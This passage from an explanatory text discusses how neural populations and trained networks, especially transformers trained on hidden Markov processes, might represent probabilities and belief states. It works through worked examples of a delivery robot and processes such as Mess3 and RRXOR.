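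One commenter on the essay compares the ideal with the Carnot engine, the most efficient heat engine that physics allows, which nobody can build but engineers still use to understand real engines. Another describes a company's spelling checker whose code was a Bayesian calculation, though after years of patches nobody there recognised it as one. Two exponents that should have been equal were different, and the difference appeared to improve the results only because the test data overlapped with the training data. After the repair, the checker performed better. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how the ideal can help find faults in a system that nobody designed as a Bayesian agent. Demski and Garrabrant don't object to ideal models that need too much computation to run, but they warn that whatever makes a model need so much computation may also make it too unlike the thing it is meant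 to explain.

The demands on storage, at least, say little against trained networks. A network can give the right credences without a table because it can learn the mapping from observations to credences directly. Samuel Gershman and Noah Goodman (2014) are among those who call this amortised inference: the system pays a large cost once, in training, and afterwards each answer is cheap. To see how it works, simulate many buildings, record in each case the observations o and the true world w, and train a network to output a probability distribution q(w | o). Score it by the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the true world. The average score splits into two parts:

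$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(w \mid o)\right] = H(w \mid o) + \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[ D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid o)\big) \right]$$

The first part, H, is the uncertainty that remains after the observations, and no network can reduce it. The second part measures how far the network's distribution is from the correct one, and it is zero only when the two agree. About eight hundred of a thousand simulated dark halls have a stopped lift, so the network scores best by outputting 0.80. It can produce this output without applying the rule for conditioning or listing the worlds.

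The hardness results do apply to computation, but they describe how the work grows with problem size, and any single network of fixed size faces only a limited range of inputs. They therefore apply to a family of networks, one for each problem size. If the work per answer grew polynomially and the family gave exact answers for every Bayesian network described to it, NP would lie inside the complexity class P/poly, however long training took. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that this would collapse a hierarchy of problem classes that researchers believe to be distinct. By Dagum and Luby's argument, answers that are always within 0.49 of the truth would have the same consequence.

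An agent that lives in one environment with a fixed structure still faces this limit in general, even though training could absorb that structure. A single Bayesian network can include a switch for every possible 3-SAT clause over a fixed set of variables, with the evidence determining which clauses are active. The network's structure never changes, but the observations can encode any 3-SAT problem over those variables. Language models that write out intermediate steps before answering get more computation for hard questions, but the same limit holds as long as the number of steps grows only polynomially. In 1987, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed a similar limit on planning. Under partial observation, an agent most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory per decision, even after an arbitrary amount of computation in advance.

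So a trained network must sometimes be wrong, or at least inexact, if the problems it faces are varied enough. The same is true of people and hand-written Bayesian software, so this is no special reason to deny that networks have credences. The theorems also don't determine where the errors fall. Training averages the score over the cases it samples, so a network can be nearly exact on common situations and badly wrong about one that occurs once in a million examples, with the error barely affecting its score. Many common situations are also easy to compute. The delivery robot's three facts form a tree with a single arrow, and if a network put the chance of a stopped lift in the dark hall at 0.60 instead of 0.80, computational hardness would not explain the mistake.

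## How patterns of activity can encode probabilities

A network trained on simulated buildings can learn to output a probability of 0.80 that the lift has stopped when the hall is dark, but that single number is much less than a belief state over the whole building. Neuroscientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. People and animals often weigh uncertain evidence roughly as probability theory recommends, but it isn't obvious how their neurons represent the probabilities. The neuroscientists' theories include exact formulas for how a population of many units could jointly represent a probability distribution, and these formulas apply to artificial units as well as to neurons.

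In *How does the brain compute with probabilities?*, a review written by supporters of competing theories, Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024) compare three of these codes. They say that activity represents a distribution only if patterns of activity map to distributions and the brain's later computations follow the rules of probability under that mapping. The readout D in the robot example had to meet much the same conditions. Haefner and colleagues also require that the brain use the representation. Otherwise even the retina would qualify, since anyone can apply Bayes' rule to its activity.

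### Adding log-probabilities

In 2006 Wei Ji Ma, Jeffrey Beck, Peter Latham and Alexandre Pouget proposed the probabilistic population code, which builds on the fact that neurons are noisy. The number of electrical pulses, called spikes, that a neuron produces varies even when the stimulus is the same, so a given set of spike counts could have come from several stimuli, some more probable than others.

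Take two units that respond to the state of the lift. In state A (stopped), unit 1 produces 4 spikes on average in a short window and unit 2 produces 1. In state B (running), the averages are 1 and 4. Suppose that the counts vary independently around these averages according to a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random events that occur at a steady rate. Each spike from unit 1 then multiplies the odds on A by 4, and each spike from unit 2 divides them by 4. (The two averages sum to 5 in both states, so the total amount of activity doesn't favour either.) For counts r₁ and r₂,

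$$\frac{P(r_1, r_2 \mid A)}{P(r_1, r_2 \mid B)} = 4^{\,r_1 - r_2}$$

Counts of 2 and 1 give odds of 4 to 1 for A. If the two states started out equally probable, the credence that the lift is stopped is 0.80.

Now suppose that a microphone provides a second, independent observation, which drives another pair of units of the same kind and also produces counts of 2 and 1. Probability theory requires multiplying the two ratios, which gives 16 to 1, or a credence of 0.94. The network only has to add the counts. The sums are 4 and 2, and 4^(4−2) is 16. Addition does the work of multiplication because activity in this code is linear in the logarithms of the probabilities:

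$$\log P(s \mid r) = \sum_i h_i(s)\,r_i + \text{constant}$$

Here h_i(s) is a fixed weight for unit i and state s. In the example, it is the logarithm of the unit's average count in that state. The constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. The output layer of a language model has the same form. It computes a weighted sum of activations for each possible next token and treats the results as log-probabilities, up to a constant.

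Counts of 4 and 2 have the same proportions as counts of 2 and 1 but indicate more confidence, because the overall activity is higher. But activity also depends on things unrelated to the lift, such as the brightness of the scene. Echeveste and Lengyel (2018) explain in *The Redemption of Noise* when this is harmless. If brighter light doubles all the averages, a spike from unit 1 still multiplies the odds by 4, so the same readout stays correct without an estimate of the brightness. If a fogged lens changes the averages to 3 and 2 in state A and to 2 and 3 in state B, each spike changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and a readout that still used a factor of 4 would be overconfident. By 2018, experiments had tested the linear readout with at most one such factor at a time, and theoretical work suggested that a realistic variety of them could easily make it fail.

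The code is also badly suited to adding up probabilities over worlds. For example, the credence that the lift is stopped is a sum over four worlds. If the activities encode logarithms of probabilities, the network has to undo the logarithms, add the results, and take the logarithm of the total. A weighted sum of activities can't do this. According to Haefner and colleagues, networks can add up probabilities well for bell-shaped distributions if they multiply activities in pairs and divide by a pooled total. Neurons can plausibly do both, but the code is then no longer simple.

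### One possibility at a time

In a sampling code, the activity at any moment stands for a single possible world and has no probability attached. The probability of a world lies in how often the activity comes back to it:

$$P(w) \approx \frac{\text{number of moments at which the activity stands for } w}{n}$$

In the dark hall, twenty moments would ideally include twelve in world 1, four in world 2, three in world 3 and one in world 4. The lift is stopped in sixteen of the twenty, which gives a probability of 0.80. Finding this only requires ignoring the units for power and customer, whereas the same sum was awkward in a population code. The expected utility of riding up is just as easy to calculate. Riding up would have earned 10 in three of the moments, 2 in one and nothing in the rest, an average of 1.6, as in the table.

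The network can visit worlds in proportion to their probabilities without storing them. In Gibbs sampling, each unit represents one fact, and the units take turns redrawing their values at random, with probabilities that depend on the current values of the others. If the robot's power unit stays at "cut", the lift unit is at "stopped" 80% of the time and the customer unit is at "home" 75% of the time, so the activity represents world 1 for 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the time. The building with 300 facts would need 300 units, although it has 2^300 worlds.

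Estimating probabilities from samples takes time. Twenty independent samples estimate a probability of 0.80 with a typical error of 0.09, and halving the error requires four times as many samples. A world with probability 0.01 doesn't appear at all in about four out of five runs of twenty samples, so an agent can miss an unlikely but serious danger, such as the robot falling down the lift shaft. Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, treat states of the visual cortex about 20 milliseconds apart as independent samples. At that rate, twenty samples take 0.4 seconds, and an animal may have to act sooner.

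If the cortex represents probabilities by sampling, some of the variation in its activity reflects uncertainty. Orbán and colleagues built a model in which the primary visual cortex infers which combination of visual features makes up an image. A low-contrast image is consistent with more combinations than a high-contrast one, so the activity should vary more. In recordings from awake macaques, spike counts did vary more, relative to their average, when contrast was low. The researchers set most of the model's parameters from the statistics of natural images and tuned only three to neural data, so the agreement is stronger evidence than if they had tuned them all to neural data. When the screen is blank, nothing constrains the inference, so spontaneous activity should consist of samples from the prior, the distribution before any evidence. That would explain why spontaneous activity in the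 visual cortex resembles the activity that images evoke.

### Expectations instead of worlds

The third code, the distributed distributional code, goes back to work by Richard Zemel and colleagues in 1998. Each unit i has a fixed function f_i that assigns a number to every possible world, and the unit's activity is the average of that function over the belief state:

$$r_i = \mathbb{E}[f_i(w)] = \sum_{w} P(w)\,f_i(w)$$

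Suppose the robot has two such units. The function f₁ is 1 in worlds where the lift is running and 0 elsewhere, and f₂ is 1 where the lift is running and the customer is also at home. In the dark hall their activities are r₁ = 0.20 and r₂ = 0.15. (These are credences only because the functions take the values 0 and 1. A function could equally be the number of minutes until the lift arrives.)

Riding up is worth 10 if the lift runs and the customer is in, 2 if it runs and the customer is out, and 0 otherwise. This utility equals 2f₁ + 8f₂ in every world. Since the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, the same weights turn activities into expected utility:

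$$U(a,w) = \sum_i c_i(a)\,f_i(w) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad EU(a) = \sum_i c_i(a)\,r_i$$

For riding up, this gives 2 × 0.20 + 8 × 0.15 = 1.6. Before the robot saw the hall, the activities were 0.76 and 0.57, and the same weights give 6.08. Both figures match the table, but the network computes them with one layer of fixed weights, without listing the worlds and summing over them. The robot with 300 facts would need the same two units to value this action. A new goal changes only the weights, which become 2 and 4 if the value of a successful delivery drops from 10 to 6.

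The hardness results still apply, because the network has to compute the activities from its observations. Finding the average of a yes-or-no function is the inference problem that Cooper proved NP-hard. But with this code, going from beliefs to choices takes little computation. *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (Vértes and Sahani, 2019) extends the code to choices whose effects unfold over many steps, for an agent that receives only noisy information about the latent state.

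The shortcut fails when the utility is not a weighted sum of the functions the units carry. Suppose the robot can also phone the customer to come to the hall, which is worth 8 if the customer is at home and 0 if not. The customer is at home with probability 0.75, so phoning is worth 6 and beats the locker's 5. But when the lift is stopped, f₁ and f₂ each have the same value whether the customer is home or out. The two activities fit any credence from 0.15 to 0.95 that the customer is at home, so phoning could be worth from 1.2 to 7.6, and the activities don't determine whether it beats the locker.

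The network can still use the closest utility function that its units can express. If it counts every world with a stopped lift as worth 4, halfway between 0 and 8, phoning comes out at 4.4 and the robot wrongly chooses the locker. Weights fitted to past deliveries would count those worlds as worth 6 and get this case right. But if the robot then learned that the lift was stopped and the flat was empty, both units would be at 0, and the same weights would still value phoning at 6. No choice of weights can recover information that the activities lack. However, if the substitute function is within ε of the real utility in every world, the expected utility is also off by at most ε. *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (2024) notes that the approximation improves as the number of functions grows. Some versions of the code use random functions, and others use overlapping bumps.

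Decoding is ambiguous for the same reason. Haefner and colleagues explain that a pattern of activity may fit many distributions, exactly one, or none. Activities of r₁ = 0.10 and r₂ = 0.15 fit none, because they would make "the lift is running and the customer is home" more probable than "the lift is running". Combining independent evidence is also harder than in a population code, because the network must multiply activities in pairs and then rescale the products by a factor that is not easy to compute.

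The codes are less separate than these formulas suggest. Haefner and colleagues show that, for a large class of distributions, the activities of a population code determine those of a distributional code and vice versa, although the conversion can take a lot of computation. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object, switches between the two corresponding sets of numbers, one of which makes it easy to add evidence and the other to predict the next position. A brain or a trained network might do the same at different stages. Averaging samples over time also produces a distributional code. For example, a unit that is active whenever the sampled world has a running lift is active in four of the twenty moments, so its average is 0.20, the value of r₁. The linear readouts that recover belief states from some transformers fit the distributional format, since they return probabilities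 rather than logarithms.

### The decoder's uncertainty and the system's own

Suppose the two-unit system from the population code has no distribution. Another part of the network has already selected "stopped", and the two units transmit this choice by producing 4 spikes and 1 spike on average. A researcher who records counts of 2 and 1 and applies the formula will still calculate a probability of 0.80 for "stopped" and 0.20 for "running". The 0.20 describes the researcher's uncertainty about which choice produced these noisy counts, not any uncertainty in the system about the lift.

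Ujfalussy and Orbán (2022), in *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences*, warn that decoding noisy activity always yields a distribution, whether the activity encodes a distribution or a single value. They add that a single value encoded with Poisson noise is by definition a linear population code, so finding that activity fits such a code doesn't show which of the two it encodes. The risk of confusing them is greatest in what *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) calls the code-driven approach, in which researchers assume a model of how activity represents the stimulus and derive the uncertainty from it. Researchers can instead look for activity that correlates with a separate measure of uncertainty, such as one taken from behaviour.

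A longer recording can help distinguish a fixed verdict from an encoded credence. Over ten windows, the system with a fixed verdict would produce about 40 spikes from one unit and 10 from the other, and the researcher's odds would rise to 4^30 to 1. If the average activity instead encoded a credence of 0.80, a longer recording would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.80. Researchers can also check whether later choices follow the decoded uncertainty. Haefner and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Edgar Walker and colleagues decoded uncertainty from fluctuations in neural activity on individual trials and found that it predicted shifts in the animals' decision criteria. A decoding artefact alone would not predict those shifts. In their view, the result supports the claim that uncertainty is represented, but doesn't favour any particular code for it.

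Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network exactly, which removes this kind of noise, but a similar mistake is still possible. A probe fitted to labelled examples learns how often each answer is correct among similar activations. If the activations encode only that the hall is dark, and the lift is stopped in 80% of the examples with dark halls, a well-fitted probe will output 0.80 even if the network never connects lights with lifts.

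### Telling the codes apart in rats

Ujfalussy and Orbán found a natural case in which uncertainty grows predictably. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, contains place cells, each of which is most active when the animal is in certain places. While a rat runs, a rhythm called theta divides their activity into cycles of about a tenth of a second. In each cycle, the active cells trace a path that begins slightly behind the rat and ends about where it will be half a second later. The rat is more certain of where it has just been than of where it is going, so any code for uncertainty should change between the start and the end of each cycle.

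The researchers simulated a rat with 200 place cells under four schemes and worked out which features distinguish each scheme. They then looked for those features in existing recordings of four rats searching for food in a two-metre-square arena. There were eight sessions, with 68 to 242 cells recorded in each. In the table, a cell's place function gives its firing rate at each position.

| Scheme | A cell's firing rate | Expected change as uncertainty grows | Found in the rats |
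|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess only | its place function at the average position | paths in successive cycles diverge more slowly than the error grows | no |
| Product, a form of population code | the same, divided by the variance of the position | total firing falls about threefold | no, firing peaked where uncertainty was greatest |
| Distributional code | its place function averaged over the distribution | a wider variety of cells fires together | no significant change |
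| Sampling | its place function at one randomly drawn position | paths in successive cycles diverge faster than the error grows | yes, in all eight sessions |

The comparison between sampling and a best guess is the least obvious. Let σ² be the variance of the rat's belief about a future position. If the cells encode a best guess, the squared distance between the encoded and the real position grows by σ². The squared distance between the guesses in successive cycles grows by only ασ², where α is less than 1, because consecutive guesses rest on nearly the same evidence. If the cells encode random draws instead, the error grows by a further σ², to 2σ², and the distance between cycles grows by a further 2σ², to (2 + α)σ², because each cycle contains an independent draw. The distance between cycles therefore grows faster than the error if the cells are sampling, and more slowly if they encode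 a best guess.

The difference in the rats was even larger than independent draws would produce. Ujfalussy and Orbán found a possible reason. In seven of the eight sessions, successive paths alternated between the left and right of the rat's real course more often than chance would predict. A sampler that avoids its last choice covers the possibilities in fewer cycles than independent draws would.

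This is good evidence, because the study tested rival formulas on the same data instead of showing that one of them could fit. But the result assumes that these cells represent the rat's location. Haefner and colleagues point out that they may represent something more general, in which case the result might not hold. The result also concerns only what the cells do within a cycle. Samples average out into a distributional code, so a part of the brain that averages over many cycles could still receive expectations.

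Most other findings distinguish the codes less well. *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference* (Lange and Haefner, 2022) separates two reasons why neural activity varies when the stimulus stays the same. The code may be random, as in sampling, or the belief may change from trial to trial because the animal's expectations change. Changing beliefs produce similar patterns of correlation between neurons under all three codes, so such patterns are not evidence for sampling in particular.

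Researchers also disagree about whether early visual areas include the prior in what they encode. These areas might encode only the likelihood, which is how probable the sensory input would be in each state, with later areas combining it with the prior. Kuo and Walker (2026) report in *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* that no experiment has yet tested the two possibilities directly against each other. Their analysis of existing recordings indicates that the usual design, which uses a single distribution of stimuli, cannot distinguish them. They propose training animals in two contexts with different priors and then showing the same stimulus in both.

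In the lift example, suppose the prior probability that a lift is stopped is 0.50 in one building and 0.24 in another, and the evidence favours "stopped" by 4 to 1 in both. The correct credences are then 0.80 and 0.56. Units that encode the likelihood respond identically in the two buildings. A decoder that must output the credence from their activity alone can therefore do no better than use the average prior, which gives 0.70 in both. Kuo and Walker measure how far such compromises fall short of the correct answers, on average, and call the result the information gap. An experiment should make this gap large, but choosing very different priors doesn't work, because the two contexts would then share too few stimuli to compare. So far they have tested the method on simulated neurons, and the question remains open for real ones.

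### One decision or the whole scene

Even if we confirmed how a robot's activity encodes a probability distribution, we might still not know which facts the distribution covers. In *Representations of uncertainty*, Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021) distinguish systems that represent uncertainty only about whatever matters for the current decision from fully Bayesian systems, which have a joint distribution over all the latent variables in their model of the world. A task-specific robot might have a credence about the lift but only best guesses about everything else. A fully Bayesian robot has a belief state over all eight worlds, and only this robot resembles the agent of decision theory.

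The fuller representation can be reused for other tasks. If the robot's next job is to deliver a letter by the stairs, it needs a credence about the customer rather than the lift, and a fully Bayesian robot already has one. The fuller representation is also better for combining observations that share a hidden cause. Two dim camera images of the lift door may both result from one power cut, and a robot that has no distribution over the state of the power may count them as independent evidence. However, inference over many variables takes more computation.

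Koblinger and colleagues consider ordinary deep networks task-specific. A network trained to classify images with the usual logarithmic score comes to encode the probabilities of the classes in its last hidden layer, but that training doesn't require it to represent uncertainty about lighting or viewing angle. They conjecture that this omission may be why such networks can confidently misclassify images that someone has altered slightly to mislead them. The conjecture concerns networks trained for a single task, whereas a language model has to predict every kind of text, which depends more on keeping track of many things at once.

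There is little behavioural evidence from people. A suitable experiment must vary the uncertainty of several items separately and reveal which one matters only after the scene has disappeared, since otherwise participants could represent uncertainty about that item alone. Koblinger and colleagues knew of only two such studies. Both showed people several items at once, used contrast or an attention cue to make some harder to judge, and then asked about one of them. Participants' reported uncertainty matched how uncertain that item was, but they could have done this with a separate credence about each item. An experiment showing that people represent a joint distribution would need pay-offs that depend on several items together, and Koblinger and colleagues suggest spatial tasks for this in their review.

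The same experiment would be informative for a recurrent network, which can use only its internal state once the scene is gone. It would be less informative for a transformer, because its attention heads can still copy information from earlier positions when the question arrives. A correct answer could then come from a calculation that began only after the question.

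## Belief states in transformers trained on known processes

Checking a network's activations for a belief state is easiest when researchers know the correct one at every moment. Nobody can calculate it for natural text or camera images. But researchers can design a small random process with latent states, train a transformer on its output alone, and calculate what an ideal observer would believe after each token. They can then look for those beliefs in the activations.

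The processes are usually hidden Markov models. At each step, such a model emits a token and either stays in its current latent state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states, so each latent state is a possible world, and the observer's belief state gives each one a probability.

The delivery robot could treat the building as fixed while it looked around. In a hidden Markov model the latent state may change with every token, so the observer has to condition on the token and also allow for the move. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use the standard rule, which does both at once:

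$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

- η (the Greek letter eta) is the current belief state, a row of numbers with one probability for each latent state.
- x is the token that has just appeared.
- T^(x) is a square table for that token. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j.
- **1** is a column of ones, and multiplying a row by it adds up the row's entries.
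- η′ is the new belief state.

The product ηT^(x) gives, for each state j, the probability that the process emitted x and is now in j. These numbers add up to the probability of seeing x, which is the denominator, so dividing by it makes them sum to 1. The robot in the dark hall did the same dropping and rescaling. Calculating the denominator for every possible next token gives the observer's prediction before that token arrives.

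### Three latent states and seven beliefs

Shai and colleagues illustrate the rule with a process they call Zero-One-Random. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats this forever. Its three latent states, S0, S1 and SR, take their names from what comes next. With rows and columns in that order, the tables are

$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

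An observer who joins the stream at an unknown point starts with 1/3 on each state. Suppose the first token is 0. The process may have been in S0, which always emits a 0 and leads to S1, and this accounts for a probability of 1/3. Or it may have been in SR, which emits a 0 half the time and leads to S0, and this accounts for 1/6. It can't have been in S1. So

$$\eta\,T^{(0)} = \left(\tfrac16, \tfrac13, 0\right), \qquad \eta\,T^{(0)}\mathbf{1} = \tfrac12, \qquad \eta' = \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac23, 0\right)$$

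If the next token is 1, only S1 could have emitted it, and S1 always leads to SR. The rule gives (0, 0, 2/3) divided by 2/3, so the observer is now certain that a random bit comes next. Here are all the beliefs that one or two tokens can produce, with the predictions that follow from them:

| Tokens seen | S0 | S1 | SR | Next token is 0 | Token after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
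| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the starting belief, the belief after "01" and the belief after "10", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The probability that the token after that is 0 is 1/2 under the starting belief, 1 after "01" and 1/4 after "10". An observer who merged the three beliefs would still predict the next token equally well, but would predict the following one less accurately.

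From the three certain beliefs (after "01", "00" and "11"), the observer follows the cycle, and any token after "10" also leads to certainty, so the table is complete with seven belief states. The mixed-state presentation of a process is the diagram of its belief states and the steps between them. It is a hidden Markov model with belief states in place of latent states, in which the step for token x has probability ηT^(x)**1**. Zero-One-Random needs three latent states to generate its output and seven belief states to predict it. Some other processes have only a few latent states but infinitely many belief states.

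### A fractal in sixty-four dimensions

Mess3 is one of these. It has three latent states and three tokens, A, B and C, one for each state. In the version that Shai and colleagues used, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.90 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of the state it is now in with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. Because any state can emit any letter, an observer who starts with 1/3 on each state never becomes certain of the current one. Seeing an A raises the probability of A's state to 0.85. A second A raises it to 0.97, while a B lowers it to 0.36 and puts 0.59 on B's state.

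Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Seeing an A, B or C shrinks the triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller one inside it, in a different direction for each token. The next token shrinks these smaller triangles again. The points an observer can reach this way form a fractal, a pattern in which small parts repeat the shape of the whole.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers, a 64-dimensional residual stream and a window of ten tokens to predict the next token in Mess3 sequences. Nothing in its training mentioned latent states. They then ran every possible sequence through it, recorded the 64 activations after the last layer, and calculated the correct belief for each sequence. A linear regression looked for a single map from activations a to beliefs b:

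$$b \approx W a + c$$

W has three rows of 64 numbers and c has three numbers, so the map used the same 195 numbers for tens of thousands of sequences. It recovered the fractal in fine detail. Its mean squared error was about 0.0004, so a decoded probability was typically off by about 0.02 or less.

A regression from 64 dimensions might produce a pattern from almost anything, so the researchers ran several controls. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, which keeps the fractal but breaks its link to the inputs, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle. They also fitted the map on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the other 80%, and the error was almost the same on both. When they repeated the fit at different stages of training, the points formed a blur early on, and the fractal sharpened as the network's predictions improved.

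The last control matters because training isn't always necessary for a good fit. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on processes with four latent states and six tokens. Linear readouts explained 78% to 93% of the variation in the correct beliefs, but readouts from an identical network with random weights did about as well. Readouts from a list of the last four tokens also did about as well overall, and clearly better in the processes whose tokens carried less information about the state. It seems that when a few recent tokens nearly determine the correct belief, a readout can fit well on any network that retains some information about them. The study is small, with one author and five training runs per condition, but it shows why every such experiment should include an untrained network.

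Mess3 has another weakness as a test. If b is the belief in A's state, the probability that the next token is an A works out as

$$P(\text{next is A}) = 0.114 + 0.659\,b$$

and the same holds for B and C. The three beliefs and the three next-token probabilities are thus the same information on different scales. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, point out that no linear probe can tell which of the two a network represents in this case. The network's whole training consisted of getting next-token probabilities right. The Mess3 fractal is therefore weak evidence that it keeps track of anything more.

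### Beliefs that differ only about later tokens

The RRXOR process separates belief states from next-token predictions. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same, and then starts again. No pair of tokens is correlated, so the pattern only appears in groups of three. The process has five latent states and 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. For example, an observer who knows that a new group is about to start gives 0 and 1 equal probability, and so does one who knows that the first bit of the group was a 0.

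Shai and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on RRXOR. A linear map recovered the belief states well from the activations of all the layers joined into one vector, but not from the final layer or any other single layer. The distances between pairs of correct belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between the decoded ones (an R² of 0.95), while the distances between correct next-token predictions accounted for only 31%.

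Because the regression was fitted to the correct beliefs, any good fit will reproduce the distances between them. These figures therefore don't show that the activations as a whole have this arrangement, but they do show that the activations contain distinctions that the next-token predictions lack. The fit again improved as the network's predictions did, which shows that the network learned these distinctions.

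The spread over layers also fits how a transformer works. The stream after the final layer is used only to predict the next token, and no attention head reads it, so distinctions that matter only for later tokens are not useful there. They could be useful in earlier layers, where heads at later positions can read them.

Shai and colleagues cite a theorem that a recurrent network has to store belief states to predict as well as possible, but they acknowledge that the implication is much less obvious for transformers, which can look back at the original tokens. They also mention a transformer for RRXOR whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It predicts perfectly, but its activations don't represent the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee the linear format, although training tends to produce it.

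### Updating in parallel

The update rule is recursive, so the belief after ten tokens depends on the belief after nine. An attention layer instead handles all positions at the same time, adding up contributions from the earlier tokens at each one. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what the best is that one such layer could do, then checked whether trained networks do it.

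Their answer is a sum in which each token counts as if it were the only one. Let π be the starting belief, and let T be the sum of the tables for all tokens, which moves the belief one step ahead without any new evidence. If x is the token n places back, an observer who had seen only that token would now believe

$$q_n = \frac{\pi\,T^{(x)}\,T^{n}}{\pi\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Subtracting π leaves the shift due to that token, and the layer adds up the shifts. After d tokens, the constrained belief is

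$$\pi + (q_0 - \pi) + (q_1 - \pi) + \dots + (q_{d-1} - \pi)$$

In Mess3, let m be the probability of moving to each of the other two states. One step without evidence multiplies every belief's distance from 1/3 by 1 − 3m, so a token n places back keeps a fraction (1 − 3m)^n of its influence. For m = 0.15, that is 55% after one step, 30% after two and 17% after three. The attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes, should therefore fall off with distance at this rate, whichever tokens they attend to. They did in one-layer transformers that Piotrowski and colleagues trained on Mess3. The vectors that the attention head added to the residual stream formed three clusters, one for each token, pointing towards the corners of a triangle.

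The sum only approximates the correct belief. Suppose m is 0.15 and the process emits the letter of its state with probability 0.6. After "AA", the sum gives 0.75 for A's state, while the correct belief is 0.73. After a long run of A's, the sum approaches 0.93, but the correct belief levels off at 0.82 because there is always a chance that the process has just moved. With the more reliable letters of the original Mess3 experiment, the sum gives 1.29 after "AA", which isn't a valid probability. The trained networks corrected the sum with the layer's other component, a small feed-forward network that acts on each position separately. Just after attention, the activations form a different fractal that matches the constrained sum, and after the feed-forward step they match the correct beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues can't yet describe this last correction mathematically, and the match with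 the constrained sum gradually worsens for letter reliabilities outside the range from 0.2 to 0.6.

Their most convincing result concerns values of m above 1/3, where the process changes state so often that having just been in a state is evidence against being there now. Because 1 − 3m is then negative, a token's influence changes sign with each step. Attention weights can't be negative, so one attention head shouldn't be able to represent this. Networks with a single head did get the beliefs wrong. Networks with two heads got them right, with the heads attending to alternate positions and contributing vectors in opposite directions. Correctly predicting which architecture will fail is much less likely to happen by accident than getting a good regression fit.

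A network like this can be nearly equivalent to a table of worlds like the robot's, in that reading and updating can happen in either order. But a one-layer network calculates each belief directly from the tokens rather than from the previous belief.

### Two machines with the same output

All these experiments compare activations with beliefs about the latent states of the process the researchers wrote. The network receives only tokens, and different processes can produce the same tokens.

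Suppose a second machine also emits 0, 1 and a random bit in turn, but chooses the random bit one step early. After emitting the 1, it moves with equal probability to a state that will emit a 0 or to a state that will emit a 1. Its outputs have the same probabilities as those of Zero-One-Random. After "01", an observer who assumes the first machine is certain of the latent state, while one who assumes the second assigns probability 1/2 to each of two states. The machines differ in whether the next bit is already determined, and no amount of training data can show which is the case. Decoding can't show it either, because the credences for the second machine are those for the first with the SR entry halved and written twice, so any network with a linear readout for one has an equally good linear readout for the other.

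Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data. But they argue that each process has one standard description, which groups together histories that imply the same probabilities for all possible futures, and that networks should learn beliefs over the states of the smallest generator. This excludes the second machine, because its extra state doesn't affect the probabilities of future tokens. It also means the "worlds" in such a network distinguish only what is needed to predict the data.

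The smallest generator may not have latent states in the ordinary sense, though. In a generalised hidden Markov model, the formulas stay the same but the entries of η and T^(x) need not be probabilities. They can be negative, for instance, as long as every sequence of tokens has a valid probability. According to *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), any distribution over sequences has a generator of this kind. The vector produced by the update rule is then called a predictive vector, because it determines all predictions but need not be a distribution over latent states.

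Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on two processes of this sort. One, which they call the Bloch Walk, emits four tokens. A single quantum bit could generate it, but no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can. Its predictive vectors lie in a disc. The triangle for Mess3 has three corners, one for certainty about each state, whereas the edge of a disc has infinitely many points of greatest certainty and no corners. The other, the Moon process, has a three-dimensional generalised generator but no finite classical or quantum one. (The data and the networks are entirely ordinary. The quantum description is a compact way to write down the process's statistics.)

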